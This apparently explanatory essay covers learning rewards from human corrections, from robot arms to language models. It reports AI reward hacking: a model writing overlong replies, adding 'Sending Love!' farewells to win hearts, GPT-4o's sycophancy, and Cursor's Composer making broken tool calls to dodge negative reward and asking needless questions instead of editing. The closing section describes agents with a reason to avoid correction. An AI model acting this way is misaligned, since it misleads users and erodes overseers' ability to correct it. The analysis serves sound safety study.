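Robot arms that work near people are usually designed to give way when pushed. Under the most common method, impedance control, the arm moves as if springs held it to its planned path. It returns to that path as soon as the person lets go, so someone who wants the arm to carry a mug lower has to keep correcting it until the task is over.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated the push as evidence that the robot's reward was wrong. The reward is a weighted sum, like that of Bailey's foragers, but roboticists call the components features and the coefficients weights. For carrying a mug, the features might be the arm's speed and its height above the table. The designer chooses the features and the starting weights, and the robot revises the weights during the task:

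1. The robot plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights.
2. It follows this path under impedance control, so a person can push it aside.
3. When someone pushes, it estimates the path they wanted by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. The start and end stay fixed, and the points near the pushed one move along with it.
4. It adds up each feature along both paths and changes the weights according to the difference.
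5. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

The fourth step uses the rule

θ ← θ + α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

where θ is the weight of a feature, Φ is the total of that feature along a path, and α is the step size. Suppose the height of the mug, added up over the planned path, comes to 5.0. The height weight is 0, so the robot does not care how high it carries the mug. A push bends the path down to a total of 4.0. With α = 0.2, the weight becomes 0 + 0.2 × (4.0 − 5.0) = −0.2. Height now costs reward, and the robot plans a lower path. If the new path totals 4.3 and the person pushes it down to 4.0 again, the weight falls by another 0.06. The updates shrink as the path approaches the one the person wants.

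A robot that learns a weight, rather than just storing the corrected path, can apply a correction to later parts of the task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second table later in the task. The new weight takes effect quickly because the robot recalculates its path from the weights.

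Bajcsy and colleagues derived the rule from a model of the person. They assumed that people tend to choose corrections that take little effort and lead to a path with a high reward under the true weights. They combined this with a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights and solved for the most probable weights. In this derivation α is the variance of the prior, so a designer who is confident in the starting weights should make α small.

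The full problem is too hard to solve in the fraction of a second available, so the robot simplifies it. It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set, and it never acts to learn more about them. It also plans as if nobody will push it again, so it has no reason to influence the person's feedback, a reason that agents planning further ahead can have. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference between this quick method and a much slower, more complete solution.

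If nobody pushes the robot, the two paths are the same and the weights do not change. The robot does not count the lack of a push as approval, which is sensible because the person may have looked away. But an error nobody notices will never be corrected, however often the robot repeats it.

### How well it worked

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The robot tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and moved it over a laptop in the third. Each movement took 15 seconds. Participants tried every task twice with a robot that learned from their pushes and twice with one that only gave way to them.

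With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot easier to predict, though. One participant thought a hard enough push sometimes put it into another mode.

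The learning robot could easily outperform the other robot, which always went back to the wrong path. The researchers also made the learning problem simple. They chose the correct behaviour and showed it to the participants before each task, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The robot had only two features per task, speed and the one whose weight needed correcting, so it had little opportunity to change the wrong weight. The study is good evidence that a few pushes can correct a weight within seconds when the robot already has the right feature.

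### Pushes that change several features

People find it hard to move a seven-joint arm exactly as they intend. Someone who pushes the mug down may also tilt it. If the push lowers the height total by 1.0 and raises the tilt total by 0.3, the rule also adds 0.06 to the weight for tilt. The robot then starts to prefer a tilted mug, and the person has to correct that too.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that best matches the change in the path, here the height. A person can still correct the tilt with a later push. But if one push is meant to change two features, the robot learns only one of the changes.

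A person may also use several pushes to make one correction. To get the arm round an obstacle, they might first lift it and then push it sideways, but from the lift alone, they seem to want the arm higher. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating such pushes as independent and so missing how they are related.

### Correcting something the robot cannot represent

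A more serious error occurs when the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot's arm away because it comes too close to her. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

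With the numbers above, if her sideways push lowers the height total from 5.0 to 4.6, the height weight drops from 0 to −0.08. The robot then plans a lower path that may be just as close to her. She pushes again, and the weight falls further. If she lifts the arm because it is too low, the weight goes back up, but the robot still has not learned to keep its distance.

Updating one feature at a time would not prevent this, because height may be the only known feature that changed. Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights would not help either. The probabilities must add up to one, so even if every possible weight explains the push badly, the least bad explanation gains probability. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether any of them is correct.

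### Holding back the update

Their solution uses the person's effort as a clue. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed it straight down with less force. That she pushed sideways suggests that she wanted something else. For each push u, the robot calculates u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence that the push was about those features is

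c = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where ‖u‖² measures the effort of a push and k is the number of separate forces in it, one for each of the arm's seven joints. (Bobu and colleagues write β for the confidence.) Suppose a downward push has an effort of 10 and the gentlest equivalent has an effort of 9. Then c = 7 / 2 = 3.5. If a sideways push also has an effort of 10, but a downward push with an effort of 3 would have lowered the arm as much, c = 7 / 14 = 0.5.

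The robot converts this confidence into a probability p that one of its features can explain the push, and multiplies the update by p:

θ ← θ + α · p · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

If p is 0.9 for the downward push, the height weight falls by 0.18 instead of 0.20. If p is 0.1 for the sideways push, it falls by only 0.008 instead of 0.08. (The published rule has a minus sign because it uses costs instead of rewards. Its p also depends on the size of the feature change and on the new weight, so the robot has to solve for the weight numerically.)

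To find out which values of c indicate a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm once while it carried a cup. They told each person whether to correct the distance to the table, the distance to the person or the angle of the cup. They then calculated c as if the robot had the relevant feature and as if it lacked it. c was significantly higher when the robot had the feature and close to zero when it did not. Pushes about missing features still noticeably changed the values of the known features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned wrong weights.

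They then tested the weighted update with another 12 people. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

| | Feature present | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired path, measured in features | No significant difference | Significantly smaller with the weighted update (p = 0.001) |
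| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference | Significantly smaller with the weighted update (p = 0.0025) |

(These p-values are statistical and unrelated to the p in the update.) Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the weighted update, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding the task or doing it the way they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the table but keeps holding the cup at the wrong angle.

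The method also needs preparation that would be difficult in a home. The robot can interpret its confidence only because the researchers had collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and they had to set some of the method's parameters by hand. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) lists this manual calibration as a limitation. It reports the same study of corrections, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

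### When a wrong explanation fits

The new experiments in the 2020 paper used full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights, each at nine levels of confidence, and calculated how well each explained the demonstrations.

When 12 people showed the robot how to avoid the laptop, ten of the demonstrations led it to the right weights with high confidence. When they showed it how to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which it had no feature, its confidence was low for every combination of weights, as intended.

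The researchers then changed the starting position, so that some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. From one demonstration of such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other people had taken a shorter route past the laptop, and the robot was less confident of this explanation when it considered all 12 demonstrations together. But a robot at home might see only one or two corrections before it acts on them.

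Adding features to the robot does not easily remove this weakness. Each added feature makes it less likely that an important one is missing, but it also gives the robot another way to misinterpret a push that is about a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with more features will need more varied evidence to detect that one is missing, because each input may fit some explanation even when no single explanation fits them all.

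A robot can also have low confidence when it has the right feature but a wrong model of how people use it. The robot's distance-to-table feature added up the distance at every point, so the best path by that measure dropped to the table at once and then moved just above it. Most people lowered the arm gradually instead. A single demonstration of this kind did not clearly identify the right weights, though all 12 together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this kind of error from a missing feature.

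A robot with low confidence could stop and ask what the person meant, or it could ignore the push and carry on. Ignoring the push may be reasonable if someone bumped the arm by accident. But if someone is pushing the arm away because it is too close to their face, a robot that ignores the push will give way while they push and then move the arm back.

### Adding the missing feature

RULE can't add a missing component, but a robot can ask a person for help with one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that cannot explain a correction asks the person to teach it the missing feature directly. The person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to her body, the woman in the earlier example would start with the arm beside her and move it away.

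*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the method, calls these movements feature traces. The feature's value must change steadily in one direction along each trace. The order of the points therefore shows which of any two should have the higher value, so the person doesn't have to give any numbers. A trace with ten points gives the robot 45 such comparisons. The robot uses them to learn a function from the arm's raw state to the feature, adds the feature to its reward, and then adjusts the weights using the original correction.

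Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found that their method needed less data than training a large neural network to learn a new reward from full demonstrations, and that the reward it learned worked better in new situations. A demonstration mixes the missing feature with everything else the person cares about, and the network has to separate them. The researchers tested their method on a physical robot arm and in a user study with a simulated one.

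A feature trace is useful only once the robot detects that a feature is missing. In the laptop example, the robot had a confident but wrong explanation, so nothing would have prompted it to request a trace. The person must also be able to show the feature by moving the arm. That is easy for distance from someone's body, but it is less clear how to trace a vase's fragility, which stays the same wherever the arm goes.

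### Distrusting the reward before anyone corrects it

All these methods revise the reward only after a person sees the robot do something wrong, which is too late if the first mistake destroys the robot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as uncertain from the start, especially in situations the designer did not have in mind.

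In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass along the way, so she writes a reward that favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. But the robot then encounters lava, which Alice hadn't considered. Her reward assigns lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the reward as written may drive into it.

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the places where she tested it. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour there. For any candidate θ for the true weights, the robot calculates

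P(θ | written reward) ∝ P(θ) × exp(b θ·φ) / Z(θ)

P(θ) is how likely the candidate was before the robot saw Alice's reward. φ is the average feature totals of the behaviour that her reward produces in training, so θ·φ is that behaviour's score under the candidate. The number b represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. A candidate is therefore likely if the training behaviour from Alice's reward scores high under it compared with the behaviour that other rewards would produce.

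Suppose the training area has two routes to the target. One goes around the grass in 12 steps, and the other crosses it in 8, 4 of them on grass. Each step subtracts 0.2 from the total reward. Alice could write a reward that sends the robot around the grass or one that sends it across, and she writes the first. Let b be 1.

- If each step on grass truly costs an extra 1, going round is worth −2.4 and crossing is worth −5.6. The chance that Alice would choose the reward for going round is e^−2.4 / (e^−2.4 + e^−5.6), or 96%.
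- If grass is truly harmless, crossing is worth −1.6, and the same calculation gives 31%.

If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, the robot now assigns a 76% probability to the one in which grass lowers the reward. Neither route contains lava, so candidates that give lava a weight of −10 or +10 predict Alice's choice equally well, and the robot learns nothing about lava from that choice.

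The robot must also use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a path through one square of lava would save it four steps, worth 0.8. If the robot considers rewards of −10 and +10 for lava equally likely, their average is 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward will take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each path by the worst of a sample of likely rewards. The shortcut then scores 9.2 less than the longer path, so the robot takes the longer path.

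"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could go to the lava, whereas one using inverse reward design went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

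In a harder test, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava about as well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target.

The robot's caution makes it avoid anything new, even something valuable, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Bailey's foragers, by contrast, learned to collect unfamiliar vitamins. A robot using inverse reward design would need to ask its designer about the gold, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest as a next step.

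The result has other limitations. The designer in these experiments was simulated and made simple errors, while real people may keep making the same mistake. To calculate the probabilities, the robot has to solve many planning problems, which was feasible in a small grid but would be slow in a complex world. The robot also considers only weighted sums of its features. If none of these sums comes close to what the designer wants, the robot has the same problem as the robot arm without a feature for distance to people.

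This kind of doubt also wouldn't protect a robot from coins that were harmless in training and later became poisonous without looking any different. Alice's reward for coins would have worked well in training, so the robot would have good evidence for it and no sign that anything had changed. A person who knew about the poison could still push the arm away from a coin, and the robot could explain the push because it has a feature for coins. With α = 0.2, two pushes that each prevented one pickup would change the coin weight from 0.3 to −0.1.

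## Language models whose reward is updated from new feedback

People could correct the robot arm as they watched because it made one slow movement at a time, but a chatbot writes far more replies than anyone can read. So people judge only a sample of the replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the rest. The developers then train the language model, which is the policy here, to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

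The judgements are usually choices. A rater reads two replies to the same prompt, a and b, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score R, and the scores imply a prediction:

P(rater prefers a) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(b) − R(a)))

If responses *a* and *b* have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose *a*. If *a* scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

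### How a reward model goes out of date

Suppose the first policy writes replies of 50 to 150 words, and raters tend to prefer the longer ones because the short ones leave things out. The reward model learns to add 0.01 to a reply's score for each word. Training then makes the policy's replies longer, until they reach 600 words. No rater has judged a reply of that length, but the reward model scores it 4.5 points above one of 150 words, which amounts to predicting that 99% of raters would prefer it. If most people would find the 600-word reply tedious, the policy now earns more reward for worse replies. Length is a common form of this problem, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025).

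The raters' standards have not changed. The reward model was accurate for the old policy's replies, but the policy now produces replies of a different kind. More training on the same reward model makes this worse, because the policy receives rewards as high as expected, just as the forager did with poisonous coins.

A reward model has an advantage over the forager's coin coefficient because its score is a prediction, which new human choices can contradict. If raters now compare the two lengths and 80% choose the shorter reply, the prediction of 99% is badly wrong, and training on those choices will lower the score for long replies.

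Researchers saw agents exploit outdated reward models long before chatbots were common. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from the model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues recommended training the reward model alongside the agent so that people could notice and correct such exploits.

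### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues tested how much repeated correction helps. Their policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In each round:

1. The current policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A judge chose the better reply in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 million parameters, on these choices.
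4. They trained the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

The judge was another reward model, a hundred times larger, which stood in for human raters. Its scores were also the external standard for evaluating the policy, so the researchers could compare them with the rewards the policy received. They ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

They used the KL divergence from the starting policy to measure how far the policy had moved. This is the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's replies. A divergence of 200 over a reply of the maximum 256 tokens (words or parts of words) means that the new policy makes each token, on average, about 2.2 times as probable as the starting policy did. Training subtracted a penalty for moving away,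 but at a divergence of 200 the penalty was only 0.02, which probably did little to limit this movement.

In the first round, the judge's scores collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that each round of policy training had restarted from the original policy. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed from round to round, so Wolf and colleagues provide good evidence that retraining reduces exploitation. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth with every method. The distribution of the reward model's scores also moved away from the judge's again whenever the policy had diverged far enough, most rapidly in the first round.

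Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. By the fourth round, this provides 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 from the latest round alone. A mixture of old and new comparisons, with the total held at 1,000, did only slightly better than using just the latest ones, so most of the benefit seems to have come from having more data. However, each round of reward-model training takes longer than the one before.

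Averaging the reward models from all rounds did not beat using the newest one. But with larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to the best method.

Results depended heavily on which policy was trained in the next round. The most reliable option was to discard the trained policy and start again from the original one. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it exploited the reward model again in the second round. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was by then learning from newer choices. The policy had lost much of its variety by that time, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. The agent that had almost stopped eating under a wrong objective had the same problem after its designer corrected the objective.

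Starting each round from a blend of older and newer policies was a compromise that produced steady improvement but did not fix the runs with the worst exploitation. So correcting the reward may not be enough to correct a policy that has already adapted to the wrong one. Developers of language models can go back to a saved copy, an option Bailey's foragers did not have.

It is also unclear whether many more rounds would remove the problem. Retraining is finished once the reward model is stable, meaning that if a policy trains against it and raters judge the results, retraining leaves the reward model unchanged. A theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the replies. Wolf and colleagues point out that this condition generally fails, because a small change in reward can lead to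 a very different best policy.

The experimental setup favoured retraining in one respect, because the judge's verdicts were consistent over time and correct by definition. Real raters can be fooled or hurried, and a reward model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will then still reward the wrong replies.

### Updating the reward model and the policy together

Developers can update both the policy and the reward model after every batch of choices, instead of retraining them in a few large rounds. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a policy with 9 billion parameters. A separate reward model, based on the much larger language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human choices.

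| Method | When the reward model learns | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, from the original policy's replies | Once, afterwards |
| Periodic | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | After every 64 choices | After every 64 choices |
| Online with exploration | After every 64 choices, mostly about uncertain cases | After every 64 choices |

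All three alternatives did much better than the offline method. The last one needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's results with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extended fitted curves to project a thousandfold reduction in the data needed at a million choices, but they did not run the experiment at that size.

For exploration, the reward model had 100 additional pairs of small networks. In each pair, one network kept its random starting values and the other learned from the choices between replies. The policy generated 16 replies to each prompt, and the system requested a judgement on the two replies for which the networks' predictions differed most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, one informative pair of replies was "positive" and "Neutral". A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost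 no information.

This directs scarce human attention to replies whose reward is likely to be wrong, but only if the networks disagree about those replies. If they all give a bad reply a high score, nothing prompts the system to request feedback on it. The robot that confidently mistook a detour around a person for a detour around a laptop had a similar problem.

Continuous updating can also make the policy unstable. In earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the learning signal for each reply. If the reward model gives one of two replies a 60% chance of beating the other, the usual signals are 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 for that reply and −0.1 for the other. Adding 0.02, for example, changes them to +0.12 and −0.08, which on balance encourages the policy to keep producing the kind of replies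 it already writes.

The reward model can collapse too. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compared several ways of updating it during training, using small language models and mathematics problems. With the simplest method, the reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained on a frozen reward model. Updating helped only when the researchers balanced the updates. On one set of tests, the average score was 16.7 with balancing and 15.4 without.

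The evidence that joint updating improves efficiency is strong, but the evidence that it corrects wrong or outdated rewards is weaker, because the simulator that supplied the choices in the Google DeepMind experiment also graded the final policies. A policy that learned to produce poor replies that the simulator preferred would have received a high grade.

### Patching the reward during training

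The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents joint updating as a successful remedy for outdated reward models. (Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the designer did not want.) A later experiment by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, gives reason for more caution. They trained language models for clinical counselling and for creative writing, and evaluated them against external benchmarks.

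With a frozen reward model, the counselling policy began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which it had almost never done before. The writing policy settled on one theme, and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". In both tasks, the reward kept rising, but the benchmark score rose and then fell.

Baldo and colleagues then tried correcting the reward as training went on. After every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could then write one new penalty. Another model checked every reply against the current list, and each penalty that applied subtracted 0.5:

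reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Suppose a reply scores 1.2 but begins with "Okay" and ends by offering the patient two options, and both habits are on the list. The two penalties lower its reward to 0.2, so a reply that scores 0.9 and has neither habit ranks above it. Each penalty is a new reward component with a fixed coefficient of −0.5, and RULE could not have added new components.

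| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Average reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties led to better replies and lower reward-model scores. They reduced the fall from the best score to the final one by roughly 60% in both tasks. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. The method can act only once a habit is visible. For example, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until the list included a penalty for that habit.

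Baldo and colleagues also used the habits they had found to retrain the counselling reward model. To the original 30,000 or so pairs of replies, they added about 15,000 in which the worse reply showed at least one of these habits. When they trained a new policy on the retrained model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy used mostly different exploits. Accuracy on held-out choices did not reveal the problem, since it was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one.

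This result may not conflict with the steady improvement that Wolf and colleagues found, because the two kinds of retraining differed. Wolf and colleagues collected new judgments of the latest policy's replies in every round. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, against known exploits, and chose the better reply in each pair partly because the old reward model scored it highly. Their retrained model may therefore have kept the old model's unidentified mistakes. The experiment suggests that fixing known exploits once is not enough, but it does not show that continued human feedback would fail in the same way.

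### When users' reactions become the reward

In these experiments, raters or their substitutes were trying to pick the better reply. A deployed chatbot also gets a lot of feedback from its users. This feedback is cheap to collect and always up to date, but users are not trying to train a model when they react.

Meta tested one such signal in its assistant, Meta AI, where users can put a heart on a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

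In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The model also became more cheerful. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, it added farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more hearts.

The farewells were a different kind of failure from the 600-word reply. The reward model correctly predicted that training on hearts would bring more of them, and Han and colleagues note that users often give one to end a conversation on a warm note. New data would probably have confirmed that farewells earn hearts. The mistake was giving hearts too much weight, which the researchers addressed by rebalancing hearts against the other goals. They judged a weight of 0.1 to be a healthy compromise.

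### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI ran into a similar problem with far more users, as ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

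The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

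To see how an extra signal can have this effect, suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

| Share of thumbs in the reward | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

At a share of up to 40%, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data narrows the gap but doesn't change which reply scores higher. Above 40%, training favours flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

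The update passed most of its tests. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they relied partly on the same signal that the update had just added to the reward and were unlikely to reveal that the signal was misleading. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the update.

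The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and feedback, staff had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night they changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

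User feedback thus helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. Training used thumbs ratings as a reward to increase. After the release, people at OpenAI interpreted the feedback alongside other evidence. Training on more thumbs data without that interpretation might well have strengthened the flattery, since the A/B testers had approved of it.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would change the reward itself, but it would also make errors slower to detect, because long-term satisfaction takes longer to observe than a click. In the fuller account, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

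### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, whose code-completion tool learned from programmers' responses, later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on a user's behalf. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if there is no serious decline, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

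At this speed, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. The company also bases its rewards on what users do with that version rather than on judgements of replies from a much older policy. This largely avoids the problem of the 600-word reply. Feedback from real users also corrects the mistakes of simulated training, which can reproduce a computer fairly well but not the person using it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

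These gains are modest, and figures from live use need careful interpretation. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change what they ask as they get used to a model. If programmers learn to give Composer only the tasks it does well, they will keep a larger share of its edits even if it has not improved on any task.

Composer also learned two unwanted habits. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

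Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because trainers discard the example. Composer could still learn to make broken calls, because the probabilities of all its possible actions must add up to one. When training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, it makes other actions more likely, including broken calls. Staff fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, any attempt with some chance of success has a higher average reward.

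The second habit Composer learned was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it could not be punished for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too many, and the share of interactions in which Composer made an edit began to fall. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

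One of Cursor's measures, the share of Composer's edits that survive, could have hidden this habit. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 40 are hard, and that 90% of edits survive in the easy tasks but only 40% in the hard ones. If Composer edits the code in every task, 70% of its edits survive. If it asks a question in every hard task and never makes the edit, survival rises to 90%, although users get 16 fewer useful edits. Cursor does not report that this happened, but the example shows why someone needs to watch quantities that are not part of the reward.

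Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also more likely to be caught, because real users trying to get work done will complain. Treating each hack as a bug report, as they do, is reasonable as long as the hack quickly annoys users or shows up in a chart. Sycophancy did neither in OpenAI's A/B test. They are also right that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both of their examples it did not.

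Cursor can release a new version of the policy every five hours, but a faulty reward stays in use until a person notices the fault, works out its cause and changes the code. Until then, fast updates also teach the policy the unwanted habit faster. Cursor expects feedback to slow down, too. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but as Composer takes on longer tasks, they may check its work only every few hours or less often.

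### Corrections that people had to make

In all four failures of deployed systems, more feedback of the same kind would probably not have been enough.

| Unwanted behaviour | Why the existing feedback did not correct it | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: unnecessary farewells | Warm endings attracted hearts | Rebalanced hearts against other goals |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Users in the A/B test liked the new version | Changed the system prompt, then restored the old version |
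| Composer: broken tool calls | Cursor discarded the examples | Counted them as failures |
| Composer: too many questions | The reward never made asking costly | Changed the reward function |

Cursor changed the reward and let the policy relearn, whereas OpenAI first rolled back to an earlier model and left the reward for later. A rollback requires no diagnosis, so a company can return to the old model within a day while its staff are still working out what went wrong. By contrast, Li and colleagues, whose method revises a whole reward system during training, stress that seeing a reward fail is not enough to know how to change it.

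A rollback does not repair the reward, however. If OpenAI had trained the restored version again with the same reward signals, weighted the same way, it would probably have become sycophantic again. The rollback also removed whatever was good in the update, which included attempts to improve the model's memory and give it more recent data. A rollback also requires an earlier version that is known to be better. Finding one was easy for GPT-4o, which had received only five major updates in about a year. With a new version every five hours, a behavior that takes three days to notice could already be present to some degree in the last 14 versions, and staff would have to decide how far back to go.

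Restoring a model also does not undo the effects it has already had. Anyone who acted on GPT-4o's encouragement during those days still faced the consequences.

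## Agents that can influence what reward they learn

Composer learned by trial and error to keep its likely failures out of its training data. An agent that can predict how people will update its reward could plan to do the same, choosing actions partly for their effect on the update. It would then have a reason to avoid any correction that makes reward harder to earn.

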